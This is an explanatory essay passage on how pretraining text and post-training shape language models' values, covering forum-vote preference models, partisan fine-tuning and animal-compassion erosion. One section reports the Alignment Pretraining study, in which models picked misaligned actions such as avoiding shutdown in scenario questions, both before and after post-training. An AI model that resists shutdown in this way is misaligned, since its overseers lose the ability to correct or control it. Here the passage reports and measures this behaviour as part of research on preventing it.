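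Two 2026 papers, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* and *Pref-CTRL*, still use the Stanford dataset to test new ways to train or steer models. The dataset's successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and contains more than a million examples. *VPO*, a 2024 method, also uses the number of votes, so that a narrow win counts as a weaker preference than a wide one. These uses show that votes remain common in research, but they don't show that commercial assistants learn from them.

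Better evidence comes from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums. They then tested how well these models predicted which chatbot answers users preferred, and how well they judged answers on a broader test. Random guessing would score about 50% on either test.

| Votes used for training | Predicting chatbot users' choices | Broader test |
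|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |

Votes on mathematics answers were about as useful as votes from the whole of Stack Exchange. A mathematics forum contains little about politics or animal welfare, so these models had probably learned to recognize something more general, such as whether an answer is correct and complete. Reddit votes predicted chatbot users' preferences barely better than chance. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that popular Reddit comments were often jokes or relatable stories, which people rarely want from an assistant.

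Wang and colleagues then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models became better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, but not at predicting subjective preferences. Early in training, they also favored longer answers, and a model picked the winning answer 82% of the time when it was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. More training reduced this bias.

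When Wang and colleagues added the preference model to the company's own post-training, scores on internal tests rose by 4% to 8%. Forum votes can therefore improve a large AI company's assistant, though this test doesn't establish that a released Qwen model used them. The votes seem more likely to have affected the quality and style of the assistant's answers than its moral or political positions.

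### What survives identical post-training

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers need to train models on different text and then give them the same post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, changing only what the models read about AI. The web contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model that reads about such systems learns to behave like them.

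The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing an imagined situation with an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as avoiding shutdown. Most of the questions came from articles about AI safety, and the rest came from textbooks. Language models wrote documents about AI systems in situations like those in the AI safety questions, but not the textbook ones. The researchers added these documents to some of the corpora, where they made up about 1% of the text. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

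| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Even after this training, when the researchers prompted the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on questions from articles, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI.

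After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that this exposure may have made bad behaviour easier to train away, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts. A base model's disposition can therefore affect the finished assistant without pushing its behaviour in the same direction.

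The experiment in the second row of the table is the most relevant to moderation, because removing text on one subject changed a base model's behaviour. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and removed most discussion of the subject, far more than one forum's moderators could remove. The experiment also had only one training run for each corpus.

A model's memory of particular documents can survive post-training too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2, only one of which had trained on certain documents. About nine-tenths of the average measured difference between them remained after identical post-training. For Stack Exchange documents, however, the score for identifying which ones the model had trained on fell from 0.96 before post-training to 0.75 after it, where 0.5 is chance. The test measures memory, so it doesn't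 show whether the model kept any values from those documents.

#### Preference models have a past too

Preference models usually start as ordinary language models, so pretraining can also affect the rewards used to train the assistant. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading preference models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and measured the reward for every possible one-token answer. Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was small to medium (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43) and also appeared in the original pretrained models.

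The researchers then trained their own preference models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. Most of the gap between them disappeared, but only after roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Preference models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In models another team trained with a different method, a gap between Llama and Gemma remained even after more than 630,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues trace these leanings to pretraining, but not to any website. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training text, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation. Still, the results show that models trained on the same human judgments don't necessarily judge the same way.

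### When does post-training win?

Post-training seems to change a trait most when it targets that trait directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey questions on which the Democratic and Republican majorities disagreed. They first fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the share matching the Democratic one ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies.

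A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to an even balance. DPO on an even mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and rebalancing the most partisan copies required a clear majority of opposing answers. In some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture rebalanced certain copies. The copies had acquired their leanings in an earlier round of post-training, so leanings from pretraining might behave differently.

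Tice and colleagues' post-training, by contrast, did not target the behaviour they tested. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not AI systems that seek power. The researchers acknowledge that more targeted training might have removed more of the difference. The same reasoning suggests that post-training is most likely to override what a model learned from forums on subjects that developers watch closely, such as abortion. It may leave more in place in subtler habits, such as whose viewpoint a model takes when describing an eviction.

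Training can also weaken a trait it doesn't address. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on general requests for help and another on programming tasks.

| Model | Compassion for animals | General moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60.2% | 58.0% |
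| After general help | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| After programming | 65.2% | 71.9% |

The general examples almost halved the compassion score, even though they were not meant to change the model's attitude to animals. But they also lowered the score for moral reasoning, so the model may have given less thoughtful answers overall. The researchers did not compare these models with a Llama model that was not trained on the compassion documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost score those documents had originally added. The compassion test in the table also had only 30 questions.

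Training on programming did not always preserve the model's compassion. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model scored 30.3% on a larger, multilingual compassion test. The starting model would have scored about 44%, judging by its separate results for English and other languages. The model trained on general help scored 15.4%. Seawell and colleagues' evidence that training on general help does more damage than training on programming is therefore stronger than their evidence that training on programming does none.

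The evidence on model size is mixed. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma generally grew with model size, and Waight and colleagues found the same for the gap between Chinese and English answers. But Graf and colleagues found that preferences they had planted in the training text faded in larger models. Larger models may both learn more from their training text and respond better to post-training, in which case the outcome would depend on which effect was stronger.

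The wording and format of a test also affect its results. Liu and colleagues found that models exaggerated the imbalance in their post-training data when they answered directly, but roughly matched it when they reasoned first. A survey that requires an immediate choice may therefore overstate how one-sided an assistant would be in a longer answer. Some of the evidence of persistence comes from realistic prompts, though, since Waight and colleagues also used questions that people had typed into ChatGPT.

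Even when post-training clearly sets a stance, that stance may have come indirectly from a website. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the answers of larger ones that had acquired a political leaning. The smaller models picked up this leaning even though their training text contained no explicit opinion questions. An assistant trained on an older chatbot's conversations could therefore inherit leanings that the chatbot kept from its pretraining.

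The effects of pretraining and post-training are also hard to separate when both push a model in the same direction. The post-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues audited leaned further left than the pretraining corpora, so an assistant's left-leaning views could come from either stage.
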